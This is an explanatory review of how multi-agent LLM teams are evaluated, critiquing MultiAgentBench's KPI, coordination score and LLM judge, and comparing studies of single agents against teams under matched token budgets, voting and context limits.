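
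**Bargaining.** Two buyers and two sellers negotiate over one of 100 Amazon products priced from $5.80 to $149.99. Each agent has a personality, a negotiating style and priorities such as fast delivery or clearing stock. The judge rates the agents' strategies, their progress toward a deal and how constructively they interact, so the score does not directly measure who got the better price.

### How MARBLE runs a team

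The scenarios run on MARBLE, a framework that Zhu and colleagues built for the benchmark. A configuration file gives each agent a profile and lists the relationships between agents, such as agent 1 supervising agent 2. Agents can message only those they have a relationship with. In Werewolf, all messages go through the game, so the agents cannot talk secretly outside the rules.

MARBLE distinguishes planners, which assign work, from actors, which carry it out with tools. It supports four protocols. The star and tree protocols have separate planners, while in the chain and graph protocols the actors make the decisions themselves. The team works in rounds, up to 5 for research and up to 20 for Minecraft. Agents store the results of their actions in shared and individual memories and use them in later rounds.

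A planner can work in four ways:

- With a plain prompt, it writes the plan directly.
- With chain-of-thought prompting, it reasons step by step from the agents' profiles and earlier results.
- In a group discussion, several agents comment on the plan.
- In "cognitive self-evolving" planning, it writes down the outcome it expects from each task, later compares that with what happened, and uses the difference in the next plan.

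### The coordination score

A model judge rates communication and planning on a scale from 1 to 5. Communication gets 0 if the agents exchange no messages. The coordination score is the average of the two ratings, multiplied by 20 to give a figure out of 100.

The judge rates communication on whether messages were clear and fitted the agents' profiles and relationships, and whether the agents used earlier results in their decisions. It rates planning on whether roles and tasks were clear and the workload was sensible. Both rubrics also include progress on the task. For example, a top planning rating requires plans that consistently moved the team toward its goal.

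Including progress makes the coordination score harder to interpret, since the judge may rate a team's coordination highly just because the task went well. We should therefore expect some agreement between the coordination and task scores, which makes it more surprising that they often disagree.

### Milestones and the KPI

Zhu and colleagues also measure how much each agent contributes. They divide a task into milestones, intermediate steps whose completion a language model records and credits to particular agents. The key performance indicator (KPI) is

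KPI = (1 ÷ NM) × Σ n_j

where N is the number of agents, M is the number of milestones, and n_j is the number of milestones credited to agent j. In other words, the KPI is the average share of milestones that an agent contributed to.

The formula does not distinguish between reaching more milestones and having more agents work on each one. The table shows three possible results for a team of 5 agents with 10 milestones.

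| What the team does | Credits in total | KPI |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches all 10 milestones, with one agent on each | 10 | 10 ÷ 50 = 0.2 |
| Reaches all 10 milestones, with all five agents on each | 50 | 50 ÷ 50 = 1.0 |
| Reaches 4 milestones, with all five agents on each | 20 | 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4 |

The first team divides its work perfectly and finishes the job, and a manager would usually prefer it to the third team, which misses most of its milestones. But the first team scores half as much because the KPI counts division of labor as a lack of participation.

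The rules for counting milestones also cause problems. A model can list the milestones before the run or identify them during it. In the research scenario, the model checks after each round whether the team has written a meaningful set of five answers or significantly improved an earlier one. A team with a weak first draft has more room to improve, so it may earn more milestones than a team that writes a good proposal immediately.

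The model assigns credit for a milestone based on a summary of the round. It does not test whether the team would have reached the milestone without a given agent, though some later benchmarks try to measure this directly.

### Does the KPI fall in larger teams?

To test the effect of team size, Zhu and colleagues chose 20 research tasks based on papers with at least seven main authors and ran them with 1, 3, 5 and 7 agents. The KPI fell as they added agents. They interpret this as an expected trade-off between performance and the complexity of collaboration.

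The scoring instructions alone could produce this fall. If several agents contribute to a research milestone, the model is told to credit only the top two or three, so the highest possible KPI depends on team size.

| Agents | Highest KPI if three agents get credit | Highest KPI if two agents get credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

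A team of seven could reach every milestone and still have a KPI of no more than 0.43. Even without the limit, the KPI would fall whenever a new agent took over part of the work instead of contributing to all of it. In the same experiment, the task score for the teams' proposals rose gradually with team size while their KPI fell.

The coordination score improved markedly between one agent and three. The researchers take this as a sign that moderately larger teams coordinate better, but part of the improvement comes from the scoring rule. A lone agent has nobody to message, so its communication rating is 0 and it cannot score above 50 even if its planning is perfect.

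### Results for five models

The main experiment compares five models, with the agents connected in a graph. Each cell of the table gives the task score followed by the coordination score, both out of 100.

| Scenario | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 80.87 / 52.40 | 80.80 / 49.50 | 80.00 / 72.00 | 70.20 / 55.90 | 84.13 / 52.00 |
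| Minecraft | 6.12 / 54.40 | 0.21 / 75.00 | 9.15 / 69.00 | 5.05 / 63.60 | 33.60 / 61.50 |
| Database | 34.00 / 40.00 | 53.00 / 37.70 | 28.50 / 40.00 | 45.00 / 60.89 | 45.00 / 43.22 |
| Coding | 59.90 / 67.24 | 62.10 / 67.18 | 56.60 / 74.40 | 55.50 / 76.20 | 65.10 / 66.30 |
| Bargaining | 72.81 / 73.36 | 72.13 / 71.46 | 73.15 / 69.56 | 71.67 / 72.00 | 74.47 / 74.20 |
| Werewolf | 12.64 / 60.00 | 19.82 / 60.60 | 36.33 / 76.30 | 15.69 / 75.90 | 14.06 / 60.10 |

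GPT-4o mini has the highest task score in four scenarios and the highest average, 52.7 against 48.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. Without the Minecraft scenario, Llama 3.1 70B would have the higher average, 57.6 against 56.6.

Some scenarios barely separate the models. The bargaining scores span less than three points. In the database scenario, two Llama models score below the 40% expected from random picking, and two others score only five points above it. If each score came from about 100 cases, random picking would usually score between 30% and 50%, so only Llama 3.1 70B clearly beats chance. A team can do worse than chance if it keeps naming the same wrong causes.

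Werewolf was difficult for nearly every model. Villagers running on Llama 3.3 70B won 35.1% of full games, compared with 24.7% for GPT-4o villagers against GPT-4o werewolves. The other four models won between 1.2% and 9.2%. Zhu and colleagues argue that the villagers lose mostly because they do not trust one another enough to share information.

### Does coordination predict results?

The caption of the results table says that the coordination score is a good indicator of the task score because the same model leads on both in three scenarios. The table shows this in only two scenarios, bargaining and Werewolf. The version of the paper that Zhu and colleagues published at the ACL conference in July 2025 has the same numbers and caption.

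A rank correlation compares how two scores order all five models, not just the leaders. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if they are exactly opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations below are calculated from the table.

| Scenario | Highest task score | Highest coordination score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.60 |
| Minecraft | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 70B | −0.50 |
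| Database | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.11 |
| Coding | GPT-4o mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | −1.00 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 0.30 |
| Werewolf | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 |

The correlation is negative in all four scenarios with a shared goal, and in coding the two rankings are exact opposites. It is positive only in the scenarios with conflicting goals. This makes sense in Werewolf, where the villagers win by talking to each other and voting together.

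Five models are too few to say much about any single scenario. With so few, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so even the 0.90 in Werewolf is not. The coding result is significant, but in six tests there is about a one in ten chance of at least one perfect match or reversal by luck. The table contradicts the caption, but it does not show that better coordination harms a team.

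The most extreme case was in Minecraft, where Llama 3.1 70B received the highest coordination score, 75.00, but placed almost no blocks correctly, for a task score of 0.21. Zhu and colleagues traced the failure to tool use. The game could execute fewer than half of the model's commands, compared with about 80% for the other Llama models and almost all for the two GPT models. The Llama 3.1 70B agents may have planned sensibly and then failed to carry out the plan. Both rubrics included progress, yet the judge gave the team an average of 3.75 out of 5.

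The researchers conclude that a model's own abilities matter most and that coordination cannot make up for poor execution. The results are consistent with this, but they are equally consistent with a coordination score that measures something else, such as how organized the messages sound.

### How far the judge agrees with people

To check the judge, Zhu and colleagues recruited six people familiar with language-processing research to rate communication and planning in 60 Werewolf tasks. Two people rated each task, using the same instructions and inputs as the judge. The table gives the average ratings for each model.

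| Model | Communication: people / judge | Planning: people / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.62 / 3.00 | 3.06 / 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.19 / 3.12 | 3.19 / 3.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.94 / 3.89 | 3.44 / 3.89 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.75 / 4.00 | 3.44 / 3.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.61 / 3.00 | 3.33 / 3.00 |

The researchers write that human and judge ratings of communication differ by at most 0.38, but the difference for GPT-4o mini is 0.61. People rated GPT-4o mini's communication almost one point higher than Llama 3.1 8B's, while the judge gave both 3.00.

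Averages can also hide disagreement about individual games, because a rating that is too high cancels out one that is too low. The conference version therefore adds a larger study with 360 rated samples and reports the correlation between the judge's ratings and those of people. The correlation was high for communication (0.81) but low for planning (0.27), where the judge's ratings account for only about 7% of the variation in the human ones.

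The 0.81 correlation probably overstates how well the judge recognizes good communication. A rating of −1 marks runs in which the agents exchanged no messages. Ratings between 1 and 5 cannot have a standard deviation above 2, but the standard deviation was 2.35 for the judge's ratings and 2.19 for the human ratings. Many runs must therefore have been silent. The judge and the human raters can easily agree that no messages were sent, which raises the correlation even if they disagree about the quality of the messages in the other runs.

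The human raters did not agree closely with one another either. Their average correlation was 0.33, which the conference version describes as reasonable agreement. If people rate the same planning differently, a low correlation with the judge may be due as much to an unclear rubric as to a bad judge. More raters per task would help, as would narrower questions, such as whether two agents did the same work.

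All the ratings in the first comparison come from Werewolf, where coordination and task scores agree best. The two scores disagree more in coding and Minecraft, so a check there would have been more informative.

### Protocols, planning and rounds

In the research scenario, Zhu and colleagues compared the four coordination protocols. The graph did best on task score, planning and token use, although the star's task score was similar. The tree used many tokens and had the lowest task and coordination scores. Drafting and revising a proposal together may suit direct conversation better than a hierarchy, so the ranking may not carry over to other tasks. The researchers rescaled token use so that the protocol using the fewest tokens got 0 and the one using the most got 100, so these figures don't show how large the actual difference was.

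They also compared the four planning methods in the research scenario.

| Planning method | KPI | Coordination score | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 52.37 | 55.50 | 73.67 |
| Chain of thought | 51.71 | 50.00 | 77.67 |
| Group discussion | 46.35 | 49.00 | 72.67 |
| Cognitive self-evolving | 49.87 | 59.00 | 76.67 |

The abstract reports that cognitive planning improves milestone achievement by 3%. But the KPI, the paper's measure of milestones, was lower with cognitive planning (49.87) than with a plain prompt (52.37). Cognitive planning did raise the task score by exactly 3 points, so the abstract may have mislabeled that gain. In the conference version's abstract, Zhu and colleagues kept the 3% claim but dropped the claims that GPT-4o mini had the highest average task score and that the graph was the best protocol for research.

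Group discussion scored worst on all three measures. The researchers suggest that too many planners get in each other's way, as in large organizations. The drop in task score is better evidence for this than the KPI, which has the flaws described above, but the score was only one point lower than with the plain prompt.

Another experiment varied the maximum number of rounds in Minecraft, using 10 tasks and GPT-4o mini. Task and coordination scores rose between 1 and 7 rounds, then fell sharply at 10. At 20 rounds, the task score recovered and the coordination score hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues suggest that long interactions may cause agents to give conflicting instructions. This is plausible because agents can remove blocks as well as place them, but it does not explain why the task score recovered at 20 rounds. With only 10 tasks, a few unlucky runs could also have produced the dip.

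### Emergent behaviors

Zhu and colleagues describe three behaviors they consider emergent, meaning that the agents developed them without explicit instructions. They write that these "aha-moments" offer insights for collaboration at the level of artificial general intelligence.

- **Strategic information sharing:** agents choose when to reveal what they know.
- **Trust-polarized collaboration:** suspicion divides a group, for example when villagers turn on each other.
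- **Role-driven strategy iteration:** agents change their approach to suit their role as the game goes on.

The first version of the paper supports these claims with a few transcripts. In one game, a GPT-4o seer discovers a werewolf on the first night and keeps quiet for fear of becoming a target. When the werewolves attack the seer, the witch holds the healing potion for later, and the villagers lose. In another, where the villagers run on Llama 3.3 70B, the witch and the seer reveal their roles early. They pass along the sheriff's badge, which gives its holder an extra half vote, and the last villager uses that half vote to win.

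These transcripts show that agents can play the game with some sense of its strategy. They are weaker evidence of emergence, because Werewolf is popular and the models' training data probably includes many discussions of when a seer should speak up. The silent seer is also a poor example of strategic sharing, since the researchers blame the silence for the loss.

In another transcript, two research agents discuss tensor decomposition, a technique for simplifying large tables of data, and mostly repeat each other's suggestions in slightly different words. MultiAgentBench presents the exchange in its main text as an example of agents strategically developing a proposal, and calls their views insightful in the caption. But its appendix criticizes a discussion of the same ideas for being too repetitive and lacking substantive progress. If the researchers can describe similar material in both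 ways, a model judge will have trouble grading it consistently.

The conference version adds counts of each behavior, which the researchers got by having a language model search the transcripts of 500 Werewolf games and 1,000 bargaining sessions.

| Behavior | Werewolf games | Bargaining sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic information sharing | 493 of 500 | 892 of 1,000 |
| Trust-polarized collaboration | 498 of 500 | 5 of 1,000 |
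| Role-driven strategy iteration | 290 of 500 | 881 of 1,000 |

The first two behaviors occur in almost every Werewolf game, whether the villagers win 35% of the time or 1%. The rules practically require players to hide information and suspect one another, so these behaviors may come from the scenario more than from anything the agents developed. Role-driven iteration varies between models. It appeared in 89 of 100 games with Llama 3.3 70B, whose villagers were the most successful, and in between 38 and 66 games with the others. Adapting could help villagers win, or villagers who survive longer could simply have more time to adapt.

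### What the researchers list as limitations

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only six scenarios and five models, and left out the DeepSeek models. They did not test the effect of different kinds of memory or workflow. Their competitive scenarios lack repeated play and more complex negotiations, and most tasks have clear goals, unlike much real work.

These limitations concern the benchmark's coverage, and adding scenarios or models would address most of them. It would not fix the problems with the KPI formula or the weak agreement on planning.

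The benchmark also lacks a single-agent baseline except in the team-size experiment, which used 20 research tasks. For MAC-Bench, by contrast, Chen and colleagues ran a single agent on every task with the same instructions and tools as the teams, and used current models such as GPT-6 Luna.

### MASEval and newer models

In *MASEval*, Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026) reimplemented MultiAgentBench as part of a library for testing multi-agent systems. They object that MARBLE allows only a fixed set of protocols and only agents built in its own way. Their library can run the benchmark with agents built with other software packages.

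They ran two of the six scenarios on three models and three frameworks. Gemini 3.0 Flash served as the judge throughout.

| Framework | Model | Research (completion rate) | Bargaining (task score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| smolagents | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 99.0 | 89.0 |
| smolagents | GPT-5 mini | 98.1 | 91.7 |
| smolagents | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| LangGraph | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 98.0 | 82.7 |
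| LangGraph | GPT-5 mini | 95.5 | 93.6 |
| LangGraph | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| LlamaIndex | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.0 | 75.6 |
| LlamaIndex | GPT-5 mini | 92.0 | 90.8 |
| LlamaIndex | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95.8 | 87.1 |

The research scores are close to the maximum, so they do little to distinguish better teams. They are completion rates, so they can't be compared with the judge's ratings of 70 to 84 in the original study. The bargaining scores are all higher than the original range of 71.67 to 74.47. This may be because newer models negotiate better, but the judge and the code also changed.

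In bargaining, Gemini 3.0 Flash scored 89.0 with the smolagents framework and 75.6 with LlamaIndex, a gap of 13.4 points. In the original study, the gap between the best and worst of five models was 2.8 points. Emde and colleagues found that, across the three benchmarks they tested, changing the framework shifted scores by 12.4 points on average, almost as much as changing the model (14.2 points). They kept the tasks, tools and team structure the same but left each framework's default prompts and error handling in place. A model's teamwork score may therefore depend heavily on these defaults.

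The three models are among their developers' cheaper ones, so the results do not show how frontier models would perform. Neither scenario is one where the original models did poorly, such as Minecraft or Werewolf.

MASEval's documentation labels its reimplementation a beta version and warns that the developers have not validated its results against the original. The reimplementation runs on a "bug-fixed fork" of MARBLE, a corrected copy of the code, and its Minecraft scenario is untested. The documentation does not list the bugs, so anyone comparing new scores with the 2025 ones cannot tell whether those bugs affected the published table.

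According to the documentation, MARBLE cuts each agent's result to 1,000 characters and has a language model summarize what remains, and the judge then grades the summary. Zhu and colleagues print an example proposal of more than 2,000 characters. If an agent submitted one that long, the cut would remove its last answers, including the description of the approach, which the judge needs to rate feasibility.

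## Single agents given the same token budget

Neither ChatDev nor MultiAgentBench separates the effect of cooperation from the effect of extra computation. A team usually generates more text than the single agent it is compared with, and the extra text alone can raise its score.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave teams and single agents the same token budget. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent did at least as well on average as any of the five team designs.

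### How the budgets were matched

Tran and Kiela limited the number of thinking tokens, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Prompts and final answers do not count toward the limit, so it appears to exclude most of what agents send one another. They tested six limits, from 100 to 10,000 tokens per question.

The questions come from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and require multi-hop reasoning, which means combining several facts. An example would be "Which river flows through the city where the composer of *The Magic Flute* was born?" Tran and Kiela kept only the MuSiQue questions that link four facts. The agents had no search tools. They ran on Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 (a version distilled into Llama 70B) and Gemini 2.5 (Flash and Pro).

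The single agent spent the whole limit on one attempt. Each team split it among its members:

- **Sequential:** a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, and each worker does one step and passes the result on.
- **Subtask-parallel:** workers solve separate subtasks at the same time.
- **Parallel roles:** two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic each receive the whole question.
- **Debate:** two agents answer and then criticize each other.
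- **Ensemble:** several agents answer independently, and a judge picks one answer.

In the first four designs, a final agent turns the results into one answer. Tran and Kiela use the sequential team as their main comparison because it differs least from a single agent. Both reason in a single sequence from question to answer, but the team must write its intermediate results as messages.

### What the single agent gained

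The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four models and two collections.

| Limit (thinking tokens) | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
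| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent's lead is clearest at 1,000 tokens, where it beats every team by 3 to 8.5 points. At 10,000 tokens, parallel roles, debate and the ensemble nearly match it, but the sequential team is still about 4 points behind. Some teams won individual comparisons. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a 5,000-token limit, debate scored 47.0% and the single agent 41.9%. When Tran and Kiela told the single agent to first consider several interpretations of the question, it scored 45.5%.

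The single agent often stopped well below the token limit. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000, the single agent and the ensemble both got 26.3% right, but the single agent used 1,307 thinking tokens on average and the ensemble used 5,571. Calling the budgets equal therefore understates the single agent's advantage in accuracy per token.

At 100 tokens, most of the teams did better than the single agent. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because so little text leaves no room for useful reasoning. Most of the teams' gain comes from the Gemini models, whose token limit is not strictly enforced. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, Google's API counted 90 thinking tokens for the single agent and 84 for the sequential team, but the visible thoughts ran to 124 and 469 words, respectively. The team probably did more thinking than its official count suggests.

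Tran and Kiela also examined the questions that only one of the two systems answered correctly. On 1,175 MuSiQue questions with a 1,000-token limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 only as a sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes led it to an answer that the single agent missed, but it also drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases it lost, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same mistake in 9 of the 72 cases it lost, so the mistake can happen without a handoff between agents.

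### Why a message cannot add information

Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the correct answer and *C* the full context available to a single agent, including its earlier reasoning. In a team, one agent works from a message *M* that another agent wrote using *C*, so *M* = *g*(*C*).

The argument measures uncertainty in bits. *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone reads anything, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the context. The difference is the information that the context carries about the answer:

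I(Y; C) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

The message depends on the answer only through the context. Whatever the writer does to the context, whether summarizing, reordering or rephrasing it, cannot create knowledge of *Y* that was not already there. The inequality states this as

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

If a question has eight equally likely answers, the uncertainty is 3 bits. A full context that identifies the answer carries all 3 bits. A summary that omits one clue may narrow the choice to two answers and so carry only 2 bits. Someone who reads only the summary has to guess between the two and will be right half the time.

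The final step moves from information to error rates. An agent with the full context could write the same message itself and then answer from it in the best possible way, so its lowest achievable error rate cannot be higher than the team's.

This conclusion depends on three assumptions. The single agent must be able to do as much reasoning as the team, which is why the budgets have to be the same. It must also find and use every relevant detail in its context, however long the text grows. And the team must not have information that the single agent lacks. If one agent searches the web and sends its findings to another, *M* is no longer a function of the single agent's *C*. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* draws on a related result by Ao and colleagues: if two designs differ in their tools, retrieved text or transcript length, a difference in their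 scores cannot be credited to coordination.

An agent can also have information without being able to use it. The prime factors of a large number contain no more information than the number itself, but they are far more useful to someone who cannot factor it. Another agent's message can help in the same way, because its sender has already done part of the work. A single agent could do that work too, but only if it has enough tokens and makes no more mistakes than the team.

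### When teams should catch up

Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when the comparison doesn't count all the computation they use, or when the single agent uses its context badly. The inequality compares the message with the full context, but an agent that uses its context badly is in effect working from a damaged version of it, and a good message may carry more information than that version.

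They tested this with Qwen3 on MuSiQue with a 1,000-token budget. The model wrote its reasoning, a program corrupted the text, and the model then answered from the corrupted version. The single agent stayed ahead of the sequential team when the program masked 30% of the words or replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but fell behind at 70%. When the program deleted words, the single agent kept a small lead even at the heaviest level, and when it inserted irrelevant sentences, the single agent led at every level.

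Random damage is a crude approximation of failures in long tasks, where the text is intact but the model overlooks the relevant part. The irrelevant sentences come closest to that situation, and they did not reverse the ranking.

### One agent playing every role

The single agents in Tran and Kiela's study did not follow a team's plan. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the one missing from the ChatDev paper. They took workflows designed for several agents running on the same model and had one agent play every role in turn within a single conversation. At each step, a program added the next role's instructions to the end of the conversation.

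They prove that the single agent produces the same transcripts with the same probabilities as the separate agents if it sees the same text at each step as they would, and if tools and random choices behave identically. In the experiments, the single agent kept the whole conversation, so it saw more than the separate agents did.

The table compares the two versions of each of two automatically designed workflows, using GPT-4o mini. AFlow is an earlier system, and OneFlow is Xu and colleagues' system, which favors fewer agents with longer instructions. Scores are in percent.

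| Benchmark | AFlow: team | AFlow: one agent | OneFlow: team | OneFlow: one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (math) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (math) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP (questions) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that one agent matches or slightly exceeds the team. That holds for OneFlow, but with AFlow the single agent scored 3.7 points lower than the team on HotpotQA and about 2 points lower on MATH and DROP. The roles and steps did help, since both workflows usually beat plain prompting. The results suggest that much of a same-model team's benefit comes from how it breaks up the task, which one agent can follow too.

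One agent is also cheaper, because a server can store its work on earlier text and reuse it. If three steps read 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, separate agents process 6,000, while one agent with stored work processes 3,000. For AFlow on HotpotQA, the estimated cost fell from $1.44 to $0.53. These are ideal figures, calculated from the final conversation. But when Xu and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3 8B, on their own server, the single agent took about as long as the team.

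Their argument does not cover teams that mix models, because one model cannot reproduce another's answers. In a small trial with GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the mixed team scored 85.5 on DROP, between the best GPT-4o mini team (83.1) and the best Haiku team (87.5). When Kim and colleagues mixed models on a web-browsing benchmark, teams with a central planner scored 12.6 points lower on average than the same design with only the stronger model, while teams that debated scored 2 points higher.

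### The case for teams on long tasks

Other researchers have proved nearly the opposite of Tran and Kiela's result. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, discuss a 2025 proof by Tang and colleagues that a team's relative advantage grows with a task's depth (the number of steps) and width (how much each step demands). If an agent completes a step with probability σ, it completes *d* steps in a row with probability σ^*d*. With *N* agents trying each step, and a selector that picks the correct answer with probability *r* whenever one exists, the team's probability is

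[r × (1 − (1 − σ)^N)]^d

Suppose a single agent completes each step correctly with probability σ = 0.9. If three agents try each step and the selector never errs, the team completes each step with probability 0.999. After 10 steps, the single agent is still correct 35% of the time and the team 99%. After 50 steps, the figures are 0.5% and 95%. But the team makes three times as many attempts, and the formula assumes that the agents fail independently.

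Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, single reasoning models almost always failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent only one move to make and had several agents vote on each move. Their system completed more than a million steps without an error.

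An answer wins the vote when it is *k* votes ahead of every other answer. If each vote is correct with probability *p* and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

With *p* = 0.99 and no voting, an error is practically certain within a million moves. Requiring a lead of three votes would raise the chance of a perfect run to about 34%, and a lead of four would raise it to about 99%. This works only if the agents rarely make the same mistake. To reduce shared mistakes, the system also throws out responses with warning signs such as bad formatting.

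The puzzle suits this method unusually well because the researchers defined the steps in advance and the next agent needs to know only the position of the disks. A short program could also solve it. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used the puzzle to test reliability over many steps.

### The two costs that decide the winner

Anchan and Sen argue that the two sides make different assumptions about two risks of error. The attention tax is the extra risk as an agent's context grows. The handoff tax is the extra risk when an agent works from another agent's summary instead of the full record. A single agent faces only the attention tax, while a team that splits the steps starts each agent with a short context but faces the handoff tax at every handoff.

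In their example, an agent checks a ledger, one transaction per step. Each risk is the negative logarithm of the probability of success, so the risks of successive steps add up. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary takes 300. A step's risk is 0.002 plus 0.000005 for every token in the context, and a handoff adds 0.02. The table compares one agent with a team that uses a new agent for every transaction.

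| Transactions | Chance that one agent gets all right | Chance that the team gets all right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% |
| 21 | 54.4% | 53.8% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% |

The single agent outperforms the team on ledgers of up to 21 transactions but not on longer ones. The team would do better with fewer handoffs, since giving each agent four or five transactions uses the fewest tokens on a long ledger.

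If accuracy did not depend on context length, as in Tran and Kiela's case of perfect context use, every handoff would lower accuracy and a single agent would do better at any depth. Meyerson and colleagues' task is near the other extreme, because a million moves would be too long for any context, while passing on the disk positions loses almost nothing.

The proof by Tang and colleagues involves neither cost. Their gain comes from trying each step several times with no limit on computing. At equal budgets, extra attempts help only if the agents make different mistakes. If all of them fail on the same 3% of steps, voting cannot bring the error rate below 3%.

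The second agent may not be necessary even where the team wins. A single agent that cleared its context after every few transactions and continued from its own notes would have the same two sources of overhead. Success on such tasks can therefore reflect good context management rather than cooperation.

Anchan and Sen tested their model on generated ledgers, using the open language model gpt-oss-20b. A single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with fewer than 2,000 tokens of context to 71% above 36,000. The researchers measured the two effects separately and predicted from this that agents handling five transactions each would start to outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. At 20 transactions, the team reached the correct final balance on 64 of 100 ledgers and the single agent on 49. At 50 transactions, the team was correct on 18 and the single agent on 4. At 100,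 the team was correct on 10 and the single agent on none.

The team won at all three ledger lengths, as predicted. All three were longer than the length at which the team was predicted to overtake the single agent, so the experiment did not show the single agent winning on short ledgers. Both had the same token budget per transaction, but the team's handoff notes were not counted in it. The team generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent at 20 transactions and nearly the same number at 100, so the comparison at 100 is fairer. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after all the runs were complete, which makes their accurate predictions weaker evidence than predictions fixed beforehand.

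An audit by Jwalapuram and colleagues found that dividing work among agents can help a lot or very little. On a task with long tables of share prices, a division of labor designed by experts raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while six automated team designs gained at most 6.6 points. The expert design gave each investor's transactions to separate agents, so no agent had to process the whole table. The older GPT-4o barely improved, from 22.1 to 22.6. Dividing the work cannot help much if the model fails even on the short pieces.

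### Which tasks gain from a team

Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four team designs on six benchmarks, using nine models. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change from that rate for the best and worst team designs.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
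| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The change averaged −0.3% across all benchmarks and designs. The two coding benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so their small differences mean little.

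Kim and colleagues explain the extremes by decomposability, or whether a task splits into parts that agents can work on separately. In financial analysis, one agent can study regulation and news, another a company's filings and a third its operations, and a planner then combines the findings. In PlanCraft, a single agent makes an item in three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials and craft. A team assigned one agent to the recipe, one to the inventory and one to the crafting, although only the crafting was needed. Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score (0.41 and 0.42), so complexity alone does not explain why performance rose on one and fell on the other.

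Coordination may not explain all of the gain in financial analysis. Agents that search separately can find sources that a single agent never opens, and the data processing inequality does not apply when the team has information that the single agent lacks.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold is less well supported than the effect of decomposability. The agent team gained on Workbench, where the single agent was well above 45%, and hardly gained on Terminal-Bench, where it was below. The statistical term behind the threshold was also no longer significant once the researchers accounted for similarity among results from the same benchmark.

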